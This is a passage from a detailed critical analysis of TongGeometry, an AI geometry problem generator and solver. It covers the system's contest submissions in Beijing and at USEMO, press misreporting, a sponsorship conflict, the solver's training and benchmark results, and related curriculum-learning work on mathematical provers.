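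A known result therefore got through the whole selection process, and the preprint does not explain why. Liang and Xie may not have recognised the lemma, or the developers may have recognised it and considered it acceptable for a regional contest. The IMO's rules would exclude it if it had already appeared in a competition, but contestants may know a textbook lemma that has never been a contest problem.

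The lemma's success isn't surprising given what the developers were looking for. Its figure needs only six points besides the triangle, swapping B and C leaves its goal unchanged, and its short proof uses the triangle's circumcentre, which the statement doesn't mention. Geometers have kept using the lemma partly because of qualities like these. A search guided by patterns in past contests and a rubric based on what contestants enjoy is likely to rediscover many known results.

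Zhang and colleagues report only one comparison with published problems. They compared their test problems with the training data, but for another purpose. Their larger test set has 225 problems, only a small part of published olympiad geometry, and the comparison can't show whether a proposed problem is already in a textbook.

A proper novelty check would be hard to automate because the same problem can be worded in different ways. After Chen replaced a circle with the condition MD = MP, a text search for the circle would have missed the problem. Comparing coordinates would be more reliable. A program could draw a generated problem and a published one from the same triangle and check whether the points in their goals coincide, just as Z has the same coordinates whichever action draws it. But someone would first have to translate the contest archives into constructions, and Zhang and colleagues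 describe the translation from ordinary language as an underexplored problem.

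## What happened to the ten problems sent to competitions

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues sent four of TongGeometry's problems to a contest in Beijing and six to USEMO. The Beijing organisers put one of the four on an exam paper. USEMO's director passed two of the six to his reviewers, and neither appeared on the exam.

| Contest | No. | What the figure starts with | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
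| Beijing | 1 | Feet of the altitudes, two circumcentres | A midpoint | Not used |
| Beijing | 2 | Feet of the altitudes, a circle | Two equal lengths | On the exam |
| Beijing | 3 | Foot of one altitude, reflections | A parallelogram | Not used |
| Beijing | 4 | An angle bisector, reflections | Two parallel lines | Not used |
| USEMO | 1 | Incentre, two excentres | Points on one circle | Returned |
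| USEMO | 2 | Incentre, two circumcentres | Points on one circle | Returned |
| USEMO | 3 | Incentre, two right angles | Two equal lengths | Returned |
| USEMO | 4 | Incentre, its projection on AB | Two equal lengths | Shortlisted, not used |
| USEMO | 5 | Two parallelograms, two circles | A condition for points to lie on one circle | Shortlisted, not used |
| USEMO | 6 | Midpoint of a side, a right angle | Points on one circle | Returned |

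The first Beijing problem is the textbook lemma about the nine-point centre. Four of the six USEMO figures start with the incentre, as one would expect from a search weighted towards patterns in past contests.

### The Beijing round

The preprint reproduces the Beijing exam. According to its heading, this was the second paper in the preliminary round of the Beijing division of the 2024 National High School Mathematics League. Contestants had from 9:40 to 12:30 to solve four problems: an inequality, a geometry problem, a question about assigning home and away games, and a question about products of integers. TongGeometry proposed the geometry problem, which was number 2 and worth 40 of the 180 points.

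Zhang and colleagues call this contest a qualifying competition for the Chinese national team, though it is only the first of several stages. *全国高中数学联赛* (Chinese Mathematical Society, 2017) describes the later ones. About 1,200 students a year won a first prize in their province's division of the league, and a little over 200 of them went on to the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, also known as the winter camp. The 30 or so with the best scores there formed the national training team, from which coaches choose the six who go to the IMO.

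The final selection for China's 2024 IMO team came on 29 March, when the second stage of the training camp ended. According to Peking University's *北京代表队二人入选第 65 届 IMO 中国国家队* (2024), two Beijing students made the team. One of them, Wang Xianbang, won a gold medal that summer and was the medallist who checked TongGeometry's two proofs of the 2024 IMO problem.

A preliminary round comes before all of these stages. Guangdong Mathematical Society's *广东省数学会关于举办2017年全国高中数学联赛广东赛区选拔赛的通知* (2017) gives the rules for a similar round in another province. The society held it in June to choose entrants for that September's league. It wrote the exam itself and limited it to the material of the league's first paper, which stays within the school syllabus. Beijing's round was evidently harder, since it had a second paper with olympiad-style proofs. But if it served the same purpose, its contestants still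 had to pass four more selection stages to reach the IMO.

The problem may still be hard, and its selection still has some value, because Beijing has some of the strongest students in China and the organisers had room for only one geometry problem on the paper.

### The problem and a proof

In an acute triangle ABC, the altitudes AD, BE and CF meet at H. The line through F parallel to AC meets BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has centre O and meets the line AC again at P. The line through P parallel to DE meets the line AD at Q. Contestants had to prove that OD = OQ.

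The difficulty is that O is the circle's center, while D and Q lie on an altitude with no obvious connection to the circle. To connect them, let T be the point on the circle directly opposite C, so that O is the midpoint of CT.

An angle in a semicircle is a right angle, so TF is perpendicular to CF. F is the foot of the altitude from C, so AB is also perpendicular to CF at F, and T therefore lies on AB. Angle TPC is also in a semicircle, so TP is perpendicular to AC. BE is perpendicular to AC too, so TP and BE are parallel.

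Now enlarge or shrink the figure from A so that B moves to T. The line BE moves to the parallel line through T, so E moves to P. The line DE moves to the parallel line through P, and D stays on AD, so D moves to Q. Therefore TQ is parallel to BD, which is to say parallel to BC. (If T happens to be A, then P and Q are also A, and OD = OQ because D lies on the circle with diameter AC.)

T lies on the line through Q parallel to BC, so O, the midpoint of CT, is halfway between that line and BC. AD is perpendicular to both lines and meets BC at D and the parallel line at Q. Every point halfway between the lines is therefore equally far from D and Q, so OD = OQ.

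A numerical example with A at (0, 3), B at (−1, 0) and C at (2, 0) confirms this. Then D is the origin, F is (−0.7, 0.9) and G is (−0.1, 0). The centre O is (0.95, 1.35), Q is (0, 2.7) and T is (−0.1, 2.7), level with Q as the proof requires. OD² and OQ² both equal 0.95² + 1.35² = 2.725.

It is a decent olympiad problem by the standards selectors describe. A student needs only school theorems about circles and similar figures, and the whole solution depends on one idea that is easy to see once shown.

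### A condition nobody needs

The proof uses G only as a third point to fix the circle, and it never uses the fact that FG is parallel to AC. It works for any circle through C and F, because the point opposite C always falls on AB. In the numerical example, moving G to (−0.5, 0) changes O to (0.75, 0.75) and Q to (0, 1.5), and both squared distances become 1.125.

The exam could therefore have asked for a stronger result with a shorter statement: a circle through C and F, with centre O, meets AC again at P; the line through P parallel to DE meets AD at Q; prove that OD = OQ. It could also have omitted the orthocentre H, since nothing else in the problem depends on it. As printed, the parallel line makes C, G, F and P the vertices of an isosceles trapezoid, and a contestant could easily spend half an hour studying it without getting closer to a proof.

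The surplus condition probably comes from how TongGeometry constructs diagrams. Each action builds a definite object from existing points, so the program has to construct a third point, G, before it can draw a circle through C and F. It keeps or drops whole actions, so G stays in the problem as long as the circle does. AlphaGeometry, which traces premises individually, might have exposed the surplus condition, as might a person tidying the statement by hand.

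The organisers changed little. In the submitted version, the circle passes through A and the feet are the other way round, so exchanging A with C and relettering the remaining points gives the exam problem exactly. The organisers also kept the orthocentre, which the submission names but doesn't use.

### Six proposals to USEMO

USEMO's *US Ersatz Math Olympiad* describes the contest as a proof competition open to all US middle and high school students, held over two days on the Art of Problem Solving website and run largely on trust. Its organisers aim for the difficulty of the IMO and want to develop students' ability rather than measure it. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the official USA Mathematical Olympiad, doesn't sponsor it. The contest is respected, partly because coaches of the US team run it, but small. Chen (2025), in *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, counts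 139 students who handed in at least one paper that year.

Proposals for USEMO 2024 were due on 10 May. The preprint reprints the organiser's reply to Chi Zhang as proof that USEMO had shortlisted two problems. In that reply, however, the organiser wrote only that he would "try" numbers 4 and 5 on the shortlist and expected to have an answer in about two months. He returned the other four. He had also commented on some of the proposals and edited the statements of numbers 4, 5 and 6 "a lot".

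He also said that even without TongGeometry's problems, about half of that year's shortlist was geometry, most of it hard. He left out number 6 because he already had many geometry problems of that difficulty and didn't want to overwhelm a small panel. Since lack of room was at least part of the reason, we can infer little about the problem's quality from its rejection.

The USEMO shortlist is only the packet of problems sent to reviewers, so being on it means less than being on the IMO shortlist, which is already a distinction. The letter shows that an experienced director thought two of the six problems were worth his reviewers' time after he had rewritten them. The reviewers hadn't seen the problems when he wrote it, so their opinion is not known from the letter.

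### One of the shortlisted problems

Problem 5 is stated very differently from the others. Let ABC be a triangle with three different side lengths, and let D and E be the points that make ABCD and ACBE parallelograms. Lines DC and EB meet at F. Two circles pass through A, the first with centre D and the second with centre E. A line through A meets the first circle again at P and the second again at Q. Let P′ be the reflection of P in C, and Q′ the reflection of Q in B. The task is to find how PQ and AF must be related for D, E, P′ and Q′ to lie on one circle.

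The answer is that PQ must be perpendicular to AF or lie along it. Take A as the origin and write each point as a vector. Then

D = C − B, E = B − C, F = B + C, Q = −P,

where the last equation holds because the two circles are reflections of each other in A. The reflected points are P′ = 2C − P and Q′ = 2B + P. Their midpoint is B + C, which is F, and

P′ − Q′ = 2(D − P).

P is twice as far from A as the foot of the perpendicular from D to line PQ, so P − D is the mirror image of D in that line. Therefore, P′Q′ is always as long as DE, and its direction is the mirror image of DE's direction in PQ.

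If the four points lie on a circle, DE and P′Q′ are equal chords with midpoints A and F, so they are mirror images in the perpendicular bisector of AF. Reflection in PQ and reflection in that bisector therefore both turn the direction of DE into that of P′Q′, which can happen only if PQ and the bisector are parallel or perpendicular. Conversely, if PQ is parallel or perpendicular to the bisector, the four points form an isosceles trapezoid, which always has a circle through its corners.

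TongGeometry records ten kinds of fact about a finished figure, and "how must these two lines be related?" isn't one of them. Most of the ten statements name their points alphabetically in the order of drawing, but this one switches to P, Q, P′ and Q′. A person seems to have turned a fact about one particular line into a question about all lines through A, which is a better problem than just asking for a proof that four points are concyclic. The preprint doesn't separate the program's part of this statement from the human part.

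The construction in number 4, the other shortlisted problem, starts with the incentre and the perpendicular from it to AB. A figure in the preprint shows a symmetrical shortlisted problem where the goal is to prove that AP = AQ. This is presumably an edited version of number 4, since AP and AQ are equal in number 5 for every choice of the line.

### The October exam

USEMO (2024), held on 26 and 27 October 2024, had two geometry problems, numbers 3 and 5. In problem 3, I is the incentre of an acute triangle ABC, and P and Q are points on the circumcircle such that angles API and AQI are both 45 degrees. Lines PQ and BC meet at S, and H is the foot of the altitude from A. Contestants had to prove that angle AHI equals angle ISH. In problem 5, the incircle touches the sides at D, E and F, and lines BE and CF meet at G. Contestants had to prove that the circle through E, F and G contains a point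 X with two properties, one about tangent circles and the other about angles.

Neither problem resembles TongGeometry's proposals. There are no parallelograms, neither problem asks for equal lengths, and an angle fixed at 45 degrees or a point whose existence needs proof would fall outside the system's language. The organiser had rewritten both shortlisted statements, so resemblance alone might not settle whether the problems came from TongGeometry, but the credits do. MathDB's *2024 USEMO* lists Matsvei Zorka as the proposer of problem 3 and Kornpholkrit Weraarchakul as the proposer of problem 5. It also lists people for the other four, none of them a TongGeometry developer.

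The fact that the two problems didn't reach the exam is only weak evidence against them. If the 2024 packet was about as big as the 2020 one and half of it was geometry, TongGeometry's two entries were competing with 10 to 15 other geometry problems for two places. If the organisers had chosen at random, there would have been about a 70% chance that neither entry was picked.

### What the press reported

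One of the ten problems appeared on an exam, and two more reached a review panel. Several reports of the journal article in January 2026 got this count wrong.

The organisers in Beijing selected one of the system's problems, not three as China Daily reported. The newspaper also named the wrong contest, the "Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (Beijing District)". The Chinese Mathematical Olympiad is the winter camp, the national competition two stages above the preliminary round.

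The *South China Morning Post* article, which The Star carried and Peking University reposted as *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026), incorrectly claims in its opening that three of the problems "appeared" in a Chinese qualifying exam and a top American olympiad. It later correctly reports that one of four problems was selected in Beijing and two of six were shortlisted in the United States.

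The journalists' claim has a basis in the preprint's abstract, which counts three proposals as "selected in real competitions" and describes them as "earning spots" in a qualifying exam or a top olympiad. The main text is accurate, but the preprint doesn't mention that neither USEMO proposal ended up on the exam. Anyone could have checked this by the time the preprint appeared in December 2024, more than a month after the exam.

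Chi Zhang told China Daily that the system's ability to pick out high-quality problems was "a global first" and a shift from imitative solving to autonomous creation. GeoGen's earlier contest problems contradict the claim to be first, unless it is limited to programs that also prove what they propose.

### The sponsor

The CoRe Lab at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence sponsored the USEMO in 2024 and 2025, according to a line of thanks on the October 2024 exam papers and Chen's report on the 2025 results.

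The lab's director is Yixin Zhu, according to Peking University's *Yixin Zhu*. He is a corresponding author of both the preprint and the journal article, and he names another corresponding author, Song-Chun Zhu, as his doctoral adviser. So a lab led by one of TongGeometry's developers supported a contest in the same year the developers submitted problems to it, and the preprint then used the contest's response as evidence of the problems' quality. The preprint thanks Chen for helping to evaluate problems for USEMO and declares no competing interests.

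Nothing in the public record suggests that the sponsorship influenced the selection. The organiser returned four of the six problems, warned that the other two faced stiff competition, and used neither in the exam. None of TongGeometry's eight developers appears among the authors shortlisted in 2025, the second year of the sponsorship. It isn't clear whether the lab agreed to sponsor the contest before the letter. The developers should still have mentioned the sponsorship so that readers could judge the connection for themselves.

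### How much ten problems can show

The Beijing result shows that the system can produce a problem good enough for a serious contest. But one example doesn't show how often it does so, or how its problems compare with those that people write.

One success in ten is too little data to estimate precisely how often contests would use such problems. If the ten were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%, which includes the IMO's 2023 rate of roughly one proposal in 27. The sample was also far from random, since two strong contestants had read a batch of candidates and helped choose the ten. The result therefore reflects both the program's work and human selection, and nobody has measured how often contests would use the program's unscreened problems.

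Editing also makes it harder to judge how much the program contributed. The Beijing problem went onto the exam almost as submitted, so the program deserves most of the credit for its content. Its share is less clear for the USEMO problems, because the organiser rewrote both of the statements he sent on to reviewers. Human proposers get this kind of help too, but to support a claim about what a machine can propose, we need the problem statements from before and after editing.

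The missing experiment is a blind comparison. An organiser could mix machine-made and human geometry problems of similar difficulty, write them all in the same style, and ask reviewers who don't know the origins to rate them. USEMO's reviewers already rate problems for quality, and may well have rated TongGeometry's two entries in 2024. Even those few scores would be more informative than the shortlisting, because they could show whether the problems lost narrowly to better ones or the panel found them mediocre.

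Coaches also edit TongGeometry's problems for use in a weekly student contest. The contest needs a steady supply of sound problems, and a known lemma or an unnecessary parallel line matters less there than in an olympiad. A year of the contest could also provide better evidence than the ten problems sent to competitions, because it would yield many more problems, students' scores to compare with proof trace length, and coaches' corrections showing which faults the rubric keeps missing.

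## How the generated problems trained TongGeometry's own solver

TongGeometry's problems are also useful as training data, even if no one finds them beautiful. Zhang and colleagues used them to train two language models, which then guided the program as it worked on problems that people had written.

### From a problem to a training example

In the incentre example, the training input lists the steps that draw the context, from triangle ABC to the crossing point I, followed by the goal that A, I and D are collinear. The output is the steps that draw the hidden points J and K. It omits the proof because the rule engine can find it once J and K are in the figure. AlphaGeometry2's models, by contrast, are trained to write whole proofs, although its search uses only the points they generate.

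This exercise trains the policy model, which suggests the next auxiliary construction. The same problem can also supply training labels for the value model, which estimates how many steps remain. The label is two before J is drawn, one after J, and zero after K. Scoring every step, rather than only the final result, usually takes human annotators a lot of work, but the generator already has the hidden points on record, so it can label each step by counting the ones not yet drawn.

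But the stored answer is only one of many that work. In the 2024 IMO problem, TongGeometry added the point Z, the reflection of A across I. Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 instead added a point E on the line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. Triangle ABE is then similar to triangle YBI, since both have a right angle and an angle equal to half of angle B, and this links the midpoint L to the rest of the figure. A model trained on a problem with Z as its stored answer would be penalized for suggesting E, although E works just as well.

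The developers started from a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. DeepSeek-Coder is an open language model trained mainly on computer programs. Construction sequences resemble code, with steps such as IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f). The choice of starting model may not have mattered much. Chervonyi and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch on geometry with one of the same size that had first been trained on other mathematics, and the two solved about as many IMO problems. Translating the training data from a special geometry language into English also made no difference.

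After filtering, the training text came to roughly 10 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. That is about 1.5 tokens for each of the 6.69 billion problems, too few to write down even a short goal, so the models can't have trained on more than a small part of the collection. The number of problems is therefore a poor measure of how much the solver learned from. Divided among the 70.7 million configurations, the same text would allow about 141 tokens each, enough for a figure and its hidden points.

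In the first stage of training, the developers hid the goal, so the model had to suggest auxiliaries from the context alone. This suits the data, in which one configuration has about 95 goals. With the goals included, the same figure and hidden points would recur in many examples, whereas a single example without a goal can replace them all. But the context alone doesn't determine what to add. Dozens of constructions are possible for a triangle with its incentre, and a model trained without goals could learn only which are common. The second stage restored the goal so that the model could learn which construction to choose.

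Most of the generated problems need only one auxiliary point. Suppose that 90% need one and that each further point makes a problem ten times rarer. Then fewer than one problem in 1,000 would need four points, and the policy model would have few examples of how to start a long chain. The value model would also train poorly, because it could predict "one step left" for every new problem and be right 90% of the time. Trainers can compensate by repeating the longer problems or discarding some of the short ones. They can also split a four-point problem into four exercises, each with one more point already drawn than the last. But none of these methods creates new long problems, and a model trained too often on the same few may memorise them.

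Zhang and colleagues say in the preprint that their models still fail on problems that need several new points built on one another. They suspect the cause is the training data, where the number of examples falls exponentially as the number of steps rises.

### Searching for the missing points

Given a new problem, TongGeometry draws the figure and applies its rules until nothing new follows, a process called forward chaining. If the results include the goal, the problem is solved without a language model. Otherwise, the policy model supplies 256 candidate actions. The program ranks them using both models, keeps the best 64, carries out each one, and runs forward chaining on the enlarged figure. If none of the figures yields the goal, the program repeats the process from the figures it has. This method is beam search, which carries a fixed number of partial solutions forward instead of following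 every branch.

The policy model's probability for a step reflects how often similar steps followed similar figures in training, which raises familiar moves in the ranking. The value model can raise an unusual step if it predicts that the proof will then need one more point rather than three.

A bad suggestion only wastes time, because the rule engine still has to derive the goal. The search can therefore try many candidates, and evidence from AlphaGeometry2 suggests that it needs to. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models on 26 IMO problems that need auxiliary constructions. Without a search tree, they solved two problems using only the model's top suggestion and nine by drawing 32 varied suggestions. With a single search tree, they solved 38 of the 50 problems in their full test set, 22 more than the rules could solve alone.

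AlphaGeometry2 also searches in ways meant for longer chains. Some of its search trees let the model propose several points at once, so one step can replace three or four. One type of tree is narrow and deep, keeping 64 figures for ten rounds, while another keeps 512 for four. The trees run in parallel and share any facts about the original problem proved using an extra point.

### The results as they stood in 2024

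The developers tested TongGeometry on the 30 IMO problems in IMO-AG-30 and on MO-TG-225, a set of 225 olympiad problems that they translated themselves. Every system had 90 minutes per problem, which matches the IMO's allowance of four and a half hours for three problems.

| System | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry, rules and algebra only | 14 | 74 |
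| TongGeometry, rules only | 18 | 101 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average IMO gold medallist | 25.9 | – |
| TongGeometry, policy model only | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry, policy and value models | 30 | 183 |

OpenAI's general language models GPT-4o and o1-preview worked from the problems' original wording and solved few of them, even with generous scoring. When asked to prove a known theorem, such as Euler's line, they often just cited it, and Zhang and colleagues counted that as correct.

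With the value model, the solver solved two more problems in the first set, IMO-AG-30, and six more in the second. The two in IMO-AG-30 were problem 6 from 2000 and problem 6 from 2008, which the developers call the hardest in that set.

TongGeometry solved each of the 30 problems in at most 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090. AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four data-centre graphics cards to finish within 90 minutes. For a school or a coach, the lower hardware requirements may be the more useful advance.

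The preprint calls TongGeometry the first method to beat the average gold medallist on this set. But Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison table includes an earlier score of 27, which Sinha and colleagues reported in April 2024 after combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's algebraic method. In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues are also more careful about the human comparison, which they limit to "this specific dataset".

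AlphaGeometry's score of 25 may also be one too high. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaGeometry's published proof of problem 1 from 2020 is wrong, because its ninth step assumes that three points are collinear, which no earlier step proves.

The preprint says the 225 problems in the second test set, MO-TG-225, were "selected from our pool of 196 examples", but the pool is too small for that. Perhaps some examples became several problems when translated, as happened when AlphaGeometry2's developers turned 45 IMO problems into 50, or perhaps one of the numbers is a misprint. The same pool supplied the weights for the search, which steered the generator towards figures like those in the test.

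### Better data or a better engine?

TongGeometry beat AlphaGeometry on both sets. The generated problems are one possible reason, but TongGeometry also has stronger rules. Subtracting the number of problems each engine solves alone from its full system's total gives a rough estimate of how much the language models and their search contributed.

| Test set | System | Left over by the rules | Solved with the models |
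|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AG-30 | AlphaGeometry | 16 | 11 |
| IMO-AG-30 | TongGeometry | 12 | 12 |
| MO-TG-225 | AlphaGeometry | 151 | 28 |
| MO-TG-225 | TongGeometry | 124 | 82 |

On the IMO problems, the models solved almost the same number of additional problems in both systems, so the rules account for four of the five problems that separate the systems. But on MO-TG-225, TongGeometry's models solved about two thirds of the problems the rules had left unsolved, while AlphaGeometry's solved less than a fifth.

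This is the best evidence that the generated data helped, but it doesn't isolate the data's effect. The two systems also use different language models and search methods, and TongGeometry has a value model. The engine affects the second column too, because it checks every suggestion. With stronger rules, one added point may be enough where weaker rules need two, and a faster engine can test more points in 90 minutes. The choice of test also matters, because IMO-AG-30 contains problems that fit AlphaGeometry's language and MO-TG-225 contains problems that fit TongGeometry's.

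A direct test of the guided generator's contribution would keep TongGeometry's engine, models and search but train the models on AlphaGeometry's random theorems. If the score on MO-TG-225 stayed near 183, the guided generator would account for little of the solver's performance. No published experiment trains TongGeometry's models on another generator's data.

Duan and colleagues give the strongest reason for doubt, at least about the IMO problems. Their program, HAGeo, has no neural network and doesn't learn from generated problems. When its rules fail to find a proof, it searches the numerical drawing for points with an unexpected property, such as the midpoint of a segment lying on a circle that has no obvious connection with it. It picks some of these points at random, in six rounds, adds them to the figure and runs its rules again, up to 4,096 times.

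HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 IMO problems, as many as TongGeometry did with its policy model alone, and it ran on a 64-core machine with no graphics card. Even adding points at random solved 25. Duan and colleagues print HAGeo's proof of problem 6 from 2008, one of the two problems for which TongGeometry needed its value model. The proof adds only two points, each the foot of a perpendicular.

A fast engine with some luck can therefore solve most of IMO-AG-30, so a high score there is weak evidence that a solver's training data is good. Users of a Chinese olympiad app gave the benchmark's problems an average difficulty rating of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues built a harder set of 409 problems with an average rating of 3.47. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, random points solved 218, and HAGeo's heuristics solved 287. HAGeo solved only seven of the 43 problems rated from 5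 up to 6, which leaves plenty of room for a well-trained model to do better on hard problems. They did not test TongGeometry. Running HAGeo's heuristics with TongGeometry's rules on MO-TG-225 would also show how many of those 82 problems need a trained model.

The amount of data seems to matter less than the billions suggest. Li and colleagues trained a model on only 100,000 generated problems, all of which needed auxiliary constructions, and solved 22 of the 30 IMO problems, more than a version of AlphaGeometry trained on 20 million. AlphaGeometry2 could solve 27 of its 50 problems after training on about 200 million tokens, a fiftieth of TongGeometry's training text, though its rules account for 16 of the 27. These systems have different engines, so the results don't establish how much data is best. They do suggest that the first small portion of generated data produces much of the improvement,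 and that later gains have to come from harder examples or better search.

### Geometry solvers since then

Several systems have since matched TongGeometry's score on IMO-AG-30 or come close. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems, or 28 with a single search tree. It also solved 42 of the 50 problems in its wider set, where the average gold medallist scores 40.9. GenesisGeo, by Zhu and colleagues, solved 29 of the 30. The problems it couldn't solve often needed longer chains of constructions than its search could reach. TongGeometry's developers found much the same weakness in their own system.

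Nearly every solver scores at or near 30, so the set no longer separates the best ones. Chervonyi and colleagues therefore tested AlphaGeometry2 on the hardest IMO shortlist geometry problems that had never appeared in the contest, and it solved 20 of 30. TongGeometry has no published score on these problems, so it is unknown which of the two is stronger on harder problems.

*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, one of two systems that its developers entered for the 2025 IMO, as a major redesign that "builds on the success of TongGeometry". Seed-Geometry keeps the combination of trained models and forward chaining but packs common sequences of steps into single actions, such as finding the point from which an enlargement takes one circle to another. A long chain in TongGeometry's language can therefore become a short one in Seed-Geometry's, which is a way around the shortage of long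 training examples.

General language models now compete with specialised geometry solvers. In late 2024, they failed on all 30 IMO problems. Less than a year later, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO by writing complete proofs in ordinary language. Each model earned full marks on five of the six problems. Specialised solvers were still very fast. AlphaGeometry2 solved that year's geometry problem in 20 seconds from its original wording, and HAGeo took less than 20 seconds once someone had translated it. Others have combined the two approaches. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), for example, built a language-model agent called InternGeometry, described in *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*.

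The most demanding results of 2026 involve proofs in Lean, a language TongGeometry's developers had avoided. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used general language models to translate 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean and prove them. The models plan a proof as a geometer would, with lemmas and auxiliary points, and pass suitable parts to an algebra program. Lean then checks every step, including the algebra. The system proved 29 of the problems as translated. It found counterexamples to the other 14 translations and proved them after experts corrected the statements. It also translated and proved problem 2 of the 2026 IMO without human correction.

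The 14 failures came from faulty translations of sound problems. In problem 2 from 2007, the Lean statement didn't require the parallelogram ABCD to have nonzero area, so the system found a counterexample with all four corners on a line. People easily miss such gaps. In a larger set of 200 translated problems, three experts approved 157 by majority vote, and the system then refuted 22 of those.

TongGeometry reasons about one accurate drawing, so it would never consider the case of a flat parallelogram, which nobody would draw. This makes its task easier, but the scores don't reflect that. It scored 30 out of 30 by finding a proof for the figure its developers had drawn from each problem, after people had decided what the problem meant.

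## How other mathematical AI systems learn from problems made by machines

TongGeometry's generator made the solver's training problems before training began, so the solver's successes and failures did not affect what the generator made. Many newer systems instead make problems during training and choose them to suit the learner's current ability.

Developers use machine-made problems because people write few hard ones. The IMO produces only six a year. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues say that Metamath and Mathlib, two widely used libraries of computer-checked mathematics, together contain fewer than 60,000 human-written theorems. TongGeometry's generator found more unique configurations than that every 40 minutes, on average.

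### Problems just beyond reach

Most of the adaptive systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the successful ones. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others.

Suppose an attempt scores 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, and the model succeeds with probability p. Many training methods compare each score with the average, which is p. A success is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it, so the typical distance from the average is

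p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model solves the problem half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the value is only about 0.02, and nearly all the computing time goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a prover that trains on 100 proved theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would improve until it could prove the 100 theorems and then stall, because no small improvement would bring it visibly closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture. To keep learning, it would need new conjectures that it can almost prove and that help with Goldbach's.

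### Raising the difficulty in stages

Zhao and colleagues use the quantity above to choose problems for InternGeometry, their geometry agent. They built it on a general language model with 32 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as each of TongGeometry's models. At each step, the agent reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate fact. A rule engine reports whether the step worked, and the agent continues for up to 200 steps.

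Training starts with 7,000 worked examples, made from existing problems translated into the engine's language. A generator makes another 6,000 problems during training. It draws random figures, adds auxiliary constructions to suit a target complexity, and uses the engine to pick out valid constructions and goals. Complexity is the number of steps in the engine's proof, which is close to TongGeometry's proof trace length. After each round, the program moves the target complexity towards the level at which the agent's scores vary most. The problems get longer as the agent improves.

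A step earns a reward only if the whole proof succeeds and the step contributed to it. An intermediate fact counts as contributing if the engine can prove it, and an added point counts if the final proof uses it. This resembles how TongGeometry traces a proof backwards, and both methods can wrongly credit a point that the proof uses but doesn't need.

Zhao and colleagues tested the schedule by training other versions on the same amount of data for the same number of steps. They counted each of the 50 IMO problems as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded.

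| Training after the first 7,000 examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Hard problems only | 24 |
| Easy problems only | 29 |
| All difficulties mixed together | 38 |
| Difficulty raised in stages | 44 |

Hard problems alone were almost useless, because the agent failed nearly every attempt and had few successes to learn from. Most of the improvement came from training on a range of difficulties, which let the agent solve 16 more problems even when the training problems were in no particular order. Raising the difficulty in stages added another six out of 50. That is a modest gain, given that each version has only one reported score, but it is consistent with the calculation.

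InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 after training on 300 million. The smaller set is about 0.004% the size of the larger one, but that percentage overstates the difference in training because it leaves out the large amount of mathematics that InternGeometry's language model had already learned.

### A prover that writes its own conjectures

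A geometry engine can measure how long a proof is before any learner attempts the problem. Most areas of mathematics have no such engine, so a generator has to test its problems on a prover to measure how hard they are.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains a language model to be both conjecturer and prover. The model writes new statements in Lean or in Isabelle, another proof assistant, then tries to prove them, and the proof assistant checks each attempt. The correct proofs become training data for the prover, a method known as expert iteration. The conjecturer trains on its earlier statements that the prover could barely prove. As the prover improves, those statements become easy and harder ones take their place.

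STP, a 2025 prover that practiced on problems near its own level, proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems in Lean. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1%. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult competition for university students, STP proved only eight of 644 with up to 3,200 attempts at each.

Dong and Ma prefer barely provable statements, while the formula favours problems that the model solves half the time. They differ because the formula gives successes and failures equal weight, whereas expert iteration trains the model only on successes. The model therefore learns more from a proof that it finds once in 50 attempts than from one that it finds every other time, since it is already likely to produce the latter.

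Absolute Zero, another 2025 system, trains without problems written by humans. As *SPADE* (2026) describes it, a single language model writes and solves small programming puzzles, starting from one program that returns its input unchanged. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. The system checks the answer by running the program. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is one minus its average success rate at solving it, so harder puzzles bring a higher reward. *LongZero* (2026) lists later systems that extend this kind of training to games and to agents that use tools.

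### Variants of one hard problem

Absolute Zero has no particular problem to solve, whereas AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, can train for a specific problem that it has failed to prove. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, AlphaProof first learned from millions of problems translated into Lean by machine. For the hardest problems, it then generates millions of variants of each one and trains on them before trying the original again.

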